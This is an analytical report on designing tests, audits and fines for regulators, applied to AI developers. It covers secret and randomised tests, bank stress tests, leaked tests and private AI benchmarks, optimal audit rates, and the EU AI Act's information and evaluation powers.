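Suppose that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that half of all developers have evidence. (Lichtig and Mass prove the general results. The numbers for this example come from no paper.)

Lichtig and Mass prove that a regulator that chooses its test only after the developer has decided what to show will use a fixed pass mark. This mark is halfway between the regulator's estimate of a silent developer that fails and its estimate of a silent developer that passes. In the example, those estimates are 0.17 and 0.66, and the pass mark is 0.41. A developer that can prove a strength of 0.5 hides its evidence because it knows it will pass, and the regulator will then estimate its strength at 0.66. Every other informed developer between 0.41 and 0.66 also hides its evidence, as do those below 0.17.

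The regulator can win some of them over by committing in advance to a test that they might fail. Write a₁ for its estimate of a silent developer that fails, a₂ for its estimate of one that passes, and T(x) for the chance that a developer of strength x passes. Silence is then worth a₂ with probability T(x) and a₁ otherwise, so the developer shows its evidence if

T(x) ≤ (x − a₁)/(a₂ − a₁).

With the estimates above, a developer of strength 0.5 would disclose if its chance of passing were 68% or less. The proof is difficult because changing the test also changes which developers stay silent, and therefore changes a₁ and a₂.

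Lichtig and Mass show that the best pass-or-fail test fails every weak product and passes every strong one. Over a range in between, it gives each product the highest chance of passing at which the developer still discloses. The regulator can run this test without knowing x by drawing the pass mark at random. In the example, the best test sets the pass mark at about 0.46 half of the time, about 0.54 a third of the time, and somewhere between the two otherwise. The developer knows these odds but not which mark was drawn. With more than two grades, the test randomises only between neighbouring ones, so a developer may be unsure whether it will get a B or a C, but not whether it will get an A or an F.

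The random pass mark makes the test less accurate for developers that have no evidence to show. If such a developer has a strength of 0.5, the regulator estimates it at either 0.21 or 0.72, depending partly on luck. The table compares the regulator's average squared error under three tests.

| Test | Developers without evidence | Developers with evidence | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mark of 0.41, chosen after the developer decides | 0.0247 | 0.0064 | 0.0156 |
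| Fixed mark of 0.50, announced in advance | 0.0227 | 0.0059 | 0.0143 |
| Random mark from 0.46 to 0.54, odds announced in advance | 0.0230 | 0.0046 | 0.0138 |

The best fixed mark the regulator can announce in advance is 0.50. Compared with that, the random mark raises the error for developers without evidence by about 1% and lowers it for those with evidence by about 22%. The overall error falls by only 3.5%, less than half of what the regulator gains by committing to the fixed mark. At least in this example, the regulator gains most by settling the test before the developer decides what to show.

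Lichtig and Mass show that a regulator that can also commit to its decisions should treat silent developers worse than their evidence deserves, and should treat some of those that disclose better than theirs deserves. Suppose q is one half and the regulator treats a silent developer as having a strength of 0.2 if it fails the test and 0.7 if it passes. By their formula, the regulator should treat a developer that proves a strength of 0.50 as if it had proved 0.55. They cite a similar proposal by Harris and Raviv, under which a regulator might let a bank pay dividends even after the bank admits that its position is risky.

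Like random checks, the method doesn't suit a licence that is either granted or refused outright, because a developer whose evidence would lead to refusal loses nothing by staying silent. The model also assumes that a developer can show either all of its evidence or none of it. Lichtig and Mass leave open what happens when a developer has several reports and can show only some of them.

### Bank stress tests

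The longest-running debate over keeping tests secret is in bank regulation. In a stress test, the US Federal Reserve uses its own models to estimate how much a large bank would lose in an imagined crisis, and it limits the bank's risks if the result is too poor. For years it published only a broad description of those models.

The Federal Reserve gave three reasons for keeping its models secret in a 2017 memo, which Gao (2024) discusses in *Essays on Communication and Signaling*. Banks that knew the models could change their business to improve their results without reducing their risks. They might all buy the assets that did well in the models, so that one shock would hit them all. They might also copy the Federal Reserve's models and stop developing their own ability to measure risk.

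Banks object that secrecy makes the test arbitrary, because a bank can prepare as well as possible and still fail unexpectedly, and failure is expensive. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, take the complaint seriously because of evidence that banks cut mortgage lending when they were uncertain about mortgage regulation. That evidence concerns a different rule, so it supports the banks' argument only indirectly. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, adds that outsiders can't check the accuracy of a model they can't see. He uses data from the 2008 crisis to argue that inaccurate and opaque models could lead banks to misallocate resources at great cost.

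The Federal Reserve has moved towards the banks' position. In 2019 it began releasing more information about certain equations and showing how its models treat hypothetical loan portfolios. In October 2025 it proposed publishing its models in full and inviting public comment on them.

### Gaming and excessive caution

Leitner and Williams model a regulator's choice between publishing its test and keeping it secret. A bank can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The bank knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only an imperfect estimate from its model. The bank always prefers the risky asset, while society benefits from it only if it would hold enough of its value. The safe asset always passes the test, and the risky one passes if the regulator's estimate reaches the pass mark. A bank that fails must give up the risky asset and bears a cost c, such as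 a fall in its share price.

If the risky asset is worth u to the bank and passes with probability p, the bank buys it when pu is at least (1 − p)c, or

p ≥ c/(u + c).

If the regulator has published its estimate, p is either 0 or 1, and the bank buys any asset that passes, even one it knows to be dangerous. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to guess it from what it knows about the asset. A dangerous asset is less likely to pass, so the bank becomes more careful.

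It can also become too careful. Suppose u = 1, and the test passes three kinds of asset at the following rates (again invented).

| Asset | Passes the hard test | Passes the easier test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful to society | 20% | 40% |
| Useful | 60% | 80% |
| Very useful | 90% | 97% |

A bank with c = 3 buys only assets with at least a 75% chance of passing. Under the hard test, it gives up the merely useful asset, as banks complain secrecy makes them do. Under the easier test, it buys both useful kinds and still avoids the harmful one.

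Leitner and Williams prove that if the regulator can set the pass mark freely, a secret model with the right pass mark is always better than a published one. This holds even when the regulator can't commit in advance to whom it will pass.

The remedy fails if the regulator must use one pass mark for very different banks. Suppose another bank has c = 0.5, so it buys any asset with at least a one-third chance of passing. The hard test works perfectly for this bank, but under the easier test it also buys the harmful asset, so neither test works for both banks. Leitner and Williams find that when banks differ enough and the regulator must treat them alike, publishing the model can be better than hiding it.

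The regulator could also disclose a little by telling the bank only when the regulator's model rates an asset very highly. The bank can then infer that an asset without this approval is more likely to fail, so it becomes more cautious about buying it. However, the bank also buys every approved asset, including those it knows to be bad. Leitner and Williams find that this can be worthwhile when failure costs the bank little, because full secrecy would then require such a high pass mark that the regulator would reject many good investments. The journal version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) also mentions the case where a shortage of bank capital does little damage to society.

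A regulator that could freely set how much a bank loses by failing its test wouldn't need to publish anything. It could make failing ruinous, pass nearly every bank, and get as close as it liked to the ideal result. Leitner and Williams consider this unrealistic.

Daniel Tarullo, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, argued that publishing the models would force regulators to raise capital requirements to make up for banks gaming the tests. Leitner and Williams find in their model that this isn't always true, because a secret test may need a higher pass mark than a published one when banks lose little by failing. They also warn that revealing how the regulator treats hypothetical portfolios can do some of the harm of full publication. If banks know how the regulator will treat an example portfolio but not their own unusual investments, too many of them may buy the example.

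### Whose information is better

Leitner and Williams assume the bank knows everything the regulator knows and more. Gao, writing with Marc de la Barrera and Bumsoo Kim, drops this assumption, because a regulator sees every bank's positions and may understand the danger to the whole system better than any single bank. She quotes a former president of the Boston Federal Reserve, who recalled that Bank of America had no idea how exposed it was to subprime mortgages.

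When the regulator and the banks both have imperfect models, either publishing the regulator's model or keeping it secret wastes some information. If the regulator publishes it, banks buy whatever passes and ignore what they know themselves. If the regulator keeps it secret, banks decide what to buy using only what they know. Gao and her co-authors conclude that the regulator should publish its model if it is better than the banks' and keep it secret if it is worse.

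A regulator has more reason to hide its model from well-informed banks, because it most wants these banks to use their own knowledge, and they stop doing so once they can see the model. Publishing the model makes sense when the regulator wants to tell banks what to do. Gao suggests that this may have been the case in the first years after the 2008 crisis, when banks were poor at recognising risks to the system.

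In principle the regulator can use both sides' information. Gao and her co-authors show that it can add a little noise to the estimate it publishes and leave the bank a slight risk of failing, which grows as the published figure gets worse. Even a slight risk matters if failure is costly enough. For example, a bank that gains 1 from an asset and loses 100 if it fails will buy only if the chance of failure is at most 1%. The bank learns nearly everything the regulator knows from the published estimate, and uses its own information to judge the small risk that remains. By adjusting the noise, the regulator can get arbitrarily close to the decision it would make if it knew everything both sides know.

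The paper compares this with Cremer and McLean's auctions, and it has a similar weakness, since the less doubt there is, the larger the penalty has to be. The regulator also has to design the noise precisely, which requires a good understanding of the bank's information and payoffs. The simpler rule about whose model is better needs only a rough judgement and is probably more useful.

### What a predictable schedule costs

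These models assume that firms will exploit a test they can foresee. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) measured how much they do so under the US Clean Air Act, where many monitors sample the air only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. Satellite data, which also cover the other days, showed that particle pollution was about 1.6% higher on average when the monitors were off.

The gap was larger in periods of high pollution, when an area was at greater risk of violating the federal standard. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped bring the readings down. Since five of every six days are unmonitored, a 1.6% gap means the monitors understate average pollution by about 1.3%.

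That error is small, but much of a city's pollution comes from traffic, weather and sources that nobody can switch off for a day. A firm that controls everything the regulator measures has more room to adapt. In this case, the regulator could fix the problem by choosing sampling days at random, without taking any more samples.

### When a test leaks

A secret test protects the regulator only while it stays secret. The following calculations come from no paper.

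In the licence example, 700 of 1,000 developers have safe products and the regulator needs a belief of at least 0.9. Suppose the test is perfect as long as nobody knows it in advance, but with probability ℓ an unsafe developer learns it and tailors its product or answers to pass. A fine for failing, however large, doesn't deter this developer, because it won't fail. Coding the results so that the developer can't read them doesn't help either, because it has prepared for the test itself.

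All 700 safe products pass, and so do 300ℓ unsafe ones. The regulator's belief after a pass is therefore the same as if a share ℓ of the unsafe developers lied and nobody checked:

0.7/(0.7 + 0.3ℓ).

At ℓ = 0.1, the share of passing products that are safe is 0.96, and 30 unsafe products get licences. At ℓ = 0.5, the share is 0.82, which is too low for a licence. The limit on ℓ is 7/27, or about 0.26, the same as for unchecked lies. Above that limit, the regulator should refuse even developers that pass, and the 700 safe ones lose their licences because of a leak they had no part in.

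The acceptable chance of a leak is much lower when the test is imperfect. With the test from the start of the report, a pass raises the regulator's belief to only about 0.92 even without a leak, so a 6% chance of a leak brings it below 0.9.

The regulator may not notice that its test is leaking. If ℓ rises from 0 to 0.26 under the perfect test, the share of applicants who pass rises from 70% to 78%. With only 20 applicants, the pass rate varies by about ten percentage points by chance, so a regulator of a small industry could not tell whether the rise came from a leak or from chance.

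Reusing a test raises ℓ, because each use gives somebody another chance to copy it, describe it or work it out from the results. If each use carries a 5% chance of a leak that reaches all later applicants, ℓ is 1 − 0.95ⁿ after n uses and passes 0.26 after six. At 2% per use, ℓ takes 15 uses to pass 0.26, and at 1% it takes 30. Halving the chance of a leak therefore roughly doubles the life of a test, but doesn't make it permanent.

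The regulator can also keep a stock of different tests and draw one for each applicant. If it has ten and two have leaked, an unsafe developer that has prepared for both has a 20% chance of being given one of them. A pass is still good enough for a licence at that point, but not after a third leak. The regulator therefore has to retire tests that it suspects have leaked and keep writing new ones, and the tests must be different enough that preparing for one doesn't help with another.

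### Public and private tests of AI models

Leaks are a familiar problem in AI, where developers compete on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Published questions may appear in a model's training data, and a developer may focus on whatever raises its score. Some evaluators therefore keep a private set of questions, called a holdout.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates how private holdouts affect a whole market. It has six competing AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, the media, funders and 51 groups of customers. Each AI model has six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety, and each of 13 benchmarks weights them differently. Over 40 rounds, the developers decide what to invest in, using the scores to guess what the benchmarks reward. Language models play the developers, the regulator and the funders in one version, while fixed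 rules make all the decisions in another.

The researchers measured the gap between a model's score on a benchmark and how well it satisfied the customers whose needs most resembled that benchmark. In the runs with language models, when all 13 benchmarks went from public to private, the gap shrank on ten and widened on three. In the runs with fixed rules instead, it shrank on nine.

The three benchmarks that got worse measured instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. The clinical benchmark depended mainly on knowledge, but developers had put more effort into reasoning, which the benchmarks as a whole rewarded more. The private version moved some of the credit from knowledge to reasoning. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.7 on reasoning. If the weight on knowledge falls from 65% to 50%, the model's total score rises from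 0.57 to 0.60, although it is no more useful to a doctor.

The result depends on how the simulation represents privacy. Dave and colleagues assumed that a private benchmark weights abilities somewhat differently from its public counterpart. This difference stands in for several things, including the effect of models having seen the public questions. They did not simulate questions leaking one by one or tests becoming less useful with repeated use, so a regulator can't use the results to estimate how fast ℓ rises. When they kept the weights the same and made only the reporting private, the consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40% to 70% of runs. In the runs with fixed rules, nearly all of the change came from the new scoring rather than from developers investing differently.

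Dave and colleagues present these results as hypotheses to test on real leaderboards. The most important one for a regulator is that a private test may measure something slightly different from the public test it replaces. A regulator could check for this by giving both tests to models whose developers had no chance to prepare for either. Any difference in scores would then come from the tests rather than from preparation.

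## Setting audit rates and fines

Even a secret or randomly drawn test costs money each time the regulator runs it. The regulator therefore has to decide how many claims to audit and how heavily to fine a developer whose claim is false. Suppose that an audit settles a developer's whole safety claim. (If it covers only some of the safeguards, the fine has to be larger, as with random checks.)

### From certain audits to random ones

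The economic theory of costly audits began with lending. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers a firm that needs money for a project. Only the firm sees what the project earns, unless somebody pays for an audit, which reveals the earnings without error. Without an audit, the repayment can't depend on the earnings the firm reports, because the firm would always report whatever figure let it repay the least. If audits can't be random, the best contract therefore looks like ordinary debt. The firm repays a fixed sum, and if it says it has earned too little to do so, it is always audited.

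Townsend's firm gains by reporting bad results because it then repays less, whereas a developer gains by reporting good ones. The equivalent rule for a licence is therefore to audit every developer that says its product is safe. If this deters all the unsafe developers in the licence example, the regulator still has to pay for 700 audits.

Townsend shows that auditing every report of failure is wasteful. A successful firm that falsely reports failure loses everything when audited, but it would keep a substantial amount if it told the truth. It would therefore still report honestly if the lender audited slightly less often. Townsend calls this a major criticism of his own scheme and notes that tax offices and bank supervisors already choose some audits at random.

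Border and Sobel (1987), in *Samurai Accountant*, work out what the best random audits look like. Their collector, who could be a tax office or the bandits in a Kurosawa film, wants money from people whose wealth it can discover only by paying for an audit. It can never take more than a person owns. In their example, half of the people have a wealth of 1, a quarter have 2 and a quarter have 3, and an audit costs 1. Anyone caught lying loses everything. The collector does best with these terms:

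| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment if the audit confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 0% | – |

A person who has 2 and reports it honestly keeps all of it if audited and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.4. If this person claims to have only 1, they keep 1 when there is no audit, which also averages 0.4. Someone with 3 keeps 0.8 on average whatever they report. The collector is left with 1.10 per person after paying for the audits. By my calculation, it would get at most 1.00 if it audited each kind of report either always or never.

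In this scheme, honest people never lose from an audit, and those with a wealth of 2 get a refund. The refund lets the collector charge more in advance without taking more from honest people on average. The higher charge makes the report less attractive to a liar, who can't expect to collect the refund. Border and Sobel find that honest people prefer to be audited even when they dislike risk.

### The audit rate that deters a lie

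Suppose the regulator in the licence example audits a share p of all safety claims, chosen by lot. As with random checks, lying doesn't pay if the fine a liar can expect is at least as large as its expected gain from the licence:

(1 − p)B ≤ pF, which is the same as p ≥ B/(B + F).

With B = 100 and F = 300, the regulator must audit 25% of the claims, or 175 out of 700. (This formula and the other calculations for the licence example come from no paper.)

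Refunds can lower the audit rate a little further. Suppose every developer that claims to be safe pays a fee of 20, and the regulator refunds it with a bonus of 75 whenever an audit confirms the claim. An undetected lie is then worth only 80, so an audit rate of 80/380, or about 21%, is enough if a liar still loses 300 in total when caught. Honest developers break even on average. But this saves the regulator only 28 audits and requires transfers of about 11,000.

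At an audit rate of exactly 25%, an unsafe developer is indifferent between lying and telling the truth. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows how much can depend on what people do when they are indifferent. In the paper's model, audits are always accurate. An agency commits to a chance of auditing each kind of claim, and a large population of claimants then settles on whichever equilibrium is worst for the agency.

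In their two-type example, half of the claimants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. An audit costs a claimant 4 if they falsely claimed the higher payment. Lying therefore gives 2 − 4p on average and honesty gives 1, so the threshold is again 25%. Everyone who qualifies for the lower payment lies below that rate, nobody lies above it, and they might all lie at exactly 25%. The agency's payoff per claimant is 0.25 at the threshold and almost 1.875 just above it. No rate is exactly optimal, because the agency could always do slightly better by moving closer to 25% from above.

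Das and colleagues provide a fast algorithm that gets as close as the agency likes to the best achievable result, for any number of claim types. They also prove that the agency gains nothing by waiting to set audit rates until it sees how many people make each claim, provided that penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments. The best policy sometimes tolerates lying. For example, if nearly everyone qualifies for the top payment, paying it to all claimants can be cheaper than auditing them. A safety regulator can less easily tolerate lying when one false claim can cause serious harm.

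### Why some lying returns

These schemes assume that the regulator carries out the audits it has announced. But if the threat of an audit makes all 700 safety claims true, the regulator no longer has a reason to pay for the audits. Border and Sobel point out that their collector has a second reason to skip the audit, because it would have to pay a refund afterwards.

Suppose an audit costs the regulator 1, and catching a false claim is worth 50 to it because this keeps an unsafe product off the market. If the regulator decides whether to audit after receiving the claims, an audit is worthwhile when at least one claim in 50 is false. If fewer were false, the regulator would stop auditing and every unsafe developer would lie, but if more were false, it would audit everybody and nobody would lie. In equilibrium, 2% of safety claims are false and the regulator audits 25% of all safety claims.

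About 14 of the 300 unsafe developers therefore lie. The regulator receives 714 claims, audits 179 of them, catches about four liars and licenses about 11 unsafe products. Since 98% of claims are true, it is still willing to grant licences without an audit. If each unsafe product on the market causes 50 in damage, audits and damage together cost about 714. A regulator that could commit to its audits would spend 175 on them, and there would be no damage.

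A larger fine doesn't reduce lying. If F rises from 300 to 900, the audit rate falls from 25% to 10%, but 2% of claims are still false because this share depends only on the cost of an audit and the value of catching a lie. With fewer audits, the regulator licenses about 13 unsafe products instead of 11. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the general argument in his 1990 article *Penalty has no impact on crime*.

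To reduce lying, the regulator needs cheaper audits or a larger gain from catching a liar. Halving the cost of an audit halves the share of false claims to 1%. If the regulator keeps the fines it collects, catching a liar is worth 350 instead of 50, and the share falls to about 0.3%. A larger fine then does reduce lying, but the regulator also profits from fining honest developers.

Edoardo Di Porto and his co-authors used Italian tax data to estimate how much is lost when authorities cannot commit to an audit policy. They fitted a model of strategic auditing to the data and compared the existing system with one in which the authorities could commit.

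### Making the threat credible

One remedy is to give the decision to somebody with different incentives. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can do as well as if it had full commitment by handing its tax audits to a manager whose pay depends only on totals that the public can observe. If the government keeps control of the audits and commits itself to the same totals, it does worse. Border and Sobel similarly suggest that their bandits could set up a bureaucracy and reward its officials for following the rules.

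The licence regulator might pay its head of inspections to complete a published number of audits. Inspectors could then meet the target with quick, superficial visits, so the regulator would also have to test their work, for example by planting known faults.

A legislature could also give the regulator a budget that it can spend only on audits, so that skipping one saves it nothing. But the budget has to be large enough to handle more lying than the regulator expects. If it pays for 175 audits and all 1,000 developers claim to be safe, the audit rate falls to 17.5%, and a developer gains by lying as long as the regulator licenses those it didn't audit. Das and colleagues give a formula for the minimum budget in their model, where everyone gets what they claim unless an audit exposes them. With the licence example's numbers, a budget for 250 audits or fewer leaves an equilibrium in which every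 developer claims to be safe.

The regulator would need capacity for more than 250 audits but would use only about 175 when developers are honest. Jalota, Tsao and Pavone (2024), in *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs*, distinguish in the same way between the budget that makes a threat credible and the money actually spent on audits. They count the whole budget as a cost and still find that, with two types of user, auditing costs no more in total than letting people overclaim. With more than two types, this result also requires a mild condition on the fine. They tested the idea in a case study of a US federal programme that subsidises commuting.

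Concern for its reputation can also lead a regulator to carry out the audits it threatens. The regulator in the example saves 175 by skipping its audits for a year. If developers find out and stop believing its threats, audits and damage cost it 714 in every later year instead of 175. A regulator that expects to last should therefore keep auditing, but only if developers can see whether it does. To show them, it can publish how many audits it completed each year without revealing whom it will audit next.

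Developers caught lying also risk their reputations, and with them future licences. In *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (2025), people repeatedly compete for something the organiser gives away, and the organiser excludes anyone it catches exaggerating their need. The number of audits then grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For a developer that would otherwise earn three more licences worth 100 each, exclusion is roughly equivalent to a fine of 300. Exclusion is a much weaker deterrent for a developer with only one product.

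### Announcing the number of tests

A regulator can publish its audit rate in advance without revealing which claims it will audit. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, study what a regulator gains by announcing how intensively it will inspect. They focus on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular people's data from a trained AI model after they ask for the data to be deleted. Thorough removal makes the model less accurate, so its operator is tempted to do less than the law requires.

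The operator chooses how thoroughly to remove the data, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. Each test can miss a violation, but a miss is less likely when the removal is careless. If the operator fails any test, it pays a fine and has to remove the data properly. The model assumes that the tests are independent and that the auditor always uses the most powerful one available. It also counts the fine as income for the auditor.

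Lin and colleagues prove that there is exactly one equilibrium when neither side sees the other's choice in advance. In it, the auditor always runs some tests, so the operator never ignores deletion requests completely. When fines are high and there are already many requests, the auditor runs fewer tests as more arrive. This is because each request makes thorough removal more damaging to the model, so the operator becomes more careless, which is easier to detect. For example, if the fine is 20 and a test costs 1, under their formula the auditor runs about seven tests against a fairly careful operator and catches it 63% of the time, but runs fewer than five against a more careless one and catches it 90% of the time.

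They also prove that the auditor is always better off announcing the number of tests before the operator acts, because it can then choose the number with the operator's response in mind. If the number is secret, changing it can't influence the operator, so the auditor only weighs the expected fines against the cost of testing. Announcing the number doesn't always improve compliance, though. If the auditor cares enough about its finances compared with people's privacy, it announces fewer tests than it would have run in secret, and the operator removes the data less thoroughly.

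The evidence for the model is thin. Lin and colleagues calibrated it with a small classifier of handwritten digits, trained on 1,000 images, and then simulated the two sides' decisions. Announcing the tests raised the operator's payoff by up to 41% and the auditor's by up to 563%, but these figures depend on the values the model assigns to fines, accuracy and privacy. They also argue that the predictions fit audit policy in the EU, where fines are mild and some countries have increased audits, and in China, where fines are steeper and new rules require fewer audits. This comparison is a weak test because the two regions differ in many other ways.

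### Honest mistakes

An honest developer can also fail an audit because of a clerical error or an unreliable measurement. Suppose this happens in 5% of audits of true claims, and that a developer that fails loses its licence, worth 100, and pays the fine. With F = 300 and an audit rate of 25%, an honest developer has a 1.25% chance of losing 400, which is an average loss of 5.

However large the fine is, the average loss stays at 5 if the regulator lowers the audit rate to match. A larger fine means fewer audits are needed, but it makes each mistake more costly.

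| Fine | Audit rate | Audits of 700 claims | Cost of one mistake | Chance of bearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 350 | 200 | 2.5% |
| 300 | 25% | 175 | 400 | 1.25% |
| 900 | 10% | 70 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 9,900 | 1% | 7 | 10,000 | 0.05% |

If audits never made mistakes, the last row would be the best of the four, because a large enough fine lets the authorities audit almost nobody. Economists associate this argument with Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never hurts the agency or society as a whole, but they assume error-free audits and leave noisy ones to later research.

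When mistakes happen, the fine in the last row costs a few honest developers 10,000 each. A developer that has 10,000 and judges gambles by the square root of its wealth would pay about 9 to avoid this risk, compared with about 5 at a fine of 300. Courts may also refuse to enforce a fine of 10,000. A developer with assets of only 1,000 can't pay it, so an audit rate of 1% would be far too low for that developer.

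The regulator can protect honest developers by repeating every audit that finds a mismatch. If the errors are independent, an honest developer has a 0.25% chance of failing both audits, compared with a 5% chance of failing a single audit, and the regulator needs only about nine extra audits. Repetition doesn't help if the error is in the developer's own records, because the second audit will find it again.

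If a rule punishes any single failure, adding tests increases the share of compliant operators who are wrongly punished. If each test wrongly fails 5% of compliant operators, about 40% will fail at least one of ten independent tests. Lin and colleagues' auditor follows such a rule. Their main results assume no false alarms, although they report that their conclusions hold when they relax this assumption.

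Some uncertainty about audits may still be useful. Scotchmer and Slemrod (1989), in *Randomness in tax enforcement*, find that in most cases taxpayers report more income when they are less sure how much an auditor would assess. Since reducing this uncertainty costs money, they conclude that a tax office should leave some in place. A developer unsure how an auditor will read its evidence might similarly make weaker safety claims than it could. But this caution can also keep safe products off the market, just as some banks give up useful investments because they can't predict a stress test.

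### A lower fine for developers that come forward

A regulator needs fewer audits if it offers developers a lower fine for reporting their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that this doesn't weaken deterrence if the lower fine is only slightly less than what a violator would expect to pay by staying silent.

Suppose 100 of 700 licensed developers have broken a safety rule. The fine is 300 and the regulator audits 25% of developers, so staying silent costs a violator 75 on average. If the regulator charges 74 to those that come forward, all 100 do better by reporting. Breaking the rule still costs almost as much as before, so the offer barely increases the incentive to break it. The regulator then needs to audit only 25% of the other 600, which saves 25 audits. It also learns about all 100 violations, instead of the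 25 its audits would have found, and can have them fixed.

Offering a lower fine for confessing works only if developers expect enough audits. Once every violator has come forward, auditing the others will find nothing, and the regulator is again tempted to stop. If developers expected an audit rate of only 10%, staying silent would cost them 30 on average, and none would pay 74 to confess. A lower fine also does nothing about violations that the developer hasn't discovered. It may discourage the developer from looking, if finding a violation means choosing between paying the lower fine for certain and risking the full one.

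### Evidence from inspections

The theory so far covers how firms act when they might be audited, but how they act after an audit is harder to predict. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) review explanations from tax research for how audits change later behavior, such as taxpayers trying to recover their losses or learning how much the authorities can detect. They conclude that the theories don't clearly predict whether an audit will make people more or less honest afterwards.

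California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in hazardous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms that had been eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected firms' injury rates fell by 9.4% and the cost of their injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales or the firms' chances of survival.

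This shows that random inspections can make workplaces safer, but not that they work better than inspections of workplaces that inspectors choose. It also doesn't measure the effect of the threat of inspection, because the comparison firms knew they could be inspected too. Much of the improvement may have come from inspectors pointing out hazards and ordering repairs, which has little to do with whether firms report honestly.

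An experiment in Gujarat was less favourable to random visits. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator to roughly double inspections at a randomly chosen group of industrial plants, instead of letting the regulator choose where the extra visits went. Inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but compliance improved only slightly and average emissions didn't fall significantly.

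The regulator mostly reserved costly penalties for extreme polluters, which the random visits rarely found and its own inspectors were better at finding. Duflo and colleagues fitted a model to records of dealings between plants and the regulator. They estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate depends on the model, but the experiment directly showed the weak effect of the extra visits.

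The formula for the audit rate helps to explain the result, because it assumes that every liar the regulator catches loses the licence and pays the fine. If the regulator punishes only one in three of them, the audit rate in the licence example has to rise from 25% to 75%. If it punishes fewer than one in four, even auditing everybody isn't enough. Weak enforcement isn't peculiar to Gujarat. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that only 1.3% of cases before EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. (In the Gujarat auditor experiment, by contrast, auditors earned less if their readings were inaccurate.)

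An inspector's discretion also has a weakness that the pollution experiment couldn't reveal. If the regulator uses all 175 audits on the half of the developers it suspects most, the other half can lie without risk. But a regulator can combine discretion with random audits. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) considers a principal who can audit only some of the people asking for a share of a resource, and finds that the best scheme uses random audits targeted at particular reports. A licensing regulator could audit every claimant with a probability of at least 25% and let inspectors choose any further audits. How much the inspectors' judgement adds depends on what they can see from outside. Smoke or neighbours' complaints may reveal a heavily polluting plant, but a false statement about an internal test leaves fewer signs.

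## Applying the theory to AI developers

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission many of the powers these mechanisms need, but it also requires the Commission to explain itself in ways that limit how much it can keep secret. The Commission supervises providers of general-purpose AI models (such as those behind chatbots) through its AI Office.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider for its compliance documents and any other information needed to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently refusing access or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

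### What a request must reveal

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information wanted, the deadline, and the fines for a bad answer. A request for access to a model must also give reasons. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before making either kind of request.

Neither article provides for random or unannounced requests, but they don't forbid the Commission from choosing at random what to request. A developer might object that information chosen this way isn't "necessary" for assessing compliance. That objection is weaker for documents the Act already requires the developer to draw up, because the necessity condition seems to apply only to additional information.

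The regulator can still make random checks even if it has to say what it wants, because its random choice of what to check only has to stay secret until the developer has made its claims. The deadline is a bigger problem because it gives a dishonest developer time to write a record it should already have. The regulator could prevent this by having developers submit a digital fingerprint of each record when they create it, which would expose any later change.

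The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, comes closest to providing for a hidden test. The Commission must tell the developer what kind of access it wants and by when, so the developer knows that a test is coming. But the Commission can require the developer to turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, as far as this is needed to keep the evaluation confidential and sound. The developer might then not learn which questions the evaluators asked. The access can extend to the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts it, and anything the developer's own employees can access.

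The AI Office has separate powers to inspect companies over certain AI systems (products built on models). According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office*, its officials can enter business premises and examine books and data. They must inform the national authority beforehand and tell the provider the subject and purpose of the investigation when they inspect.

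### The first requests

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August. The Commission asked leading developers how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. In other requests, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

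The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which makes it less clear how binding they were. According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request about an AI system but risks a fine if it sends a misleading reply. For models, Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. Euractiv describes a more gradual procedure, in which the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered and can fine a company that ignores both.

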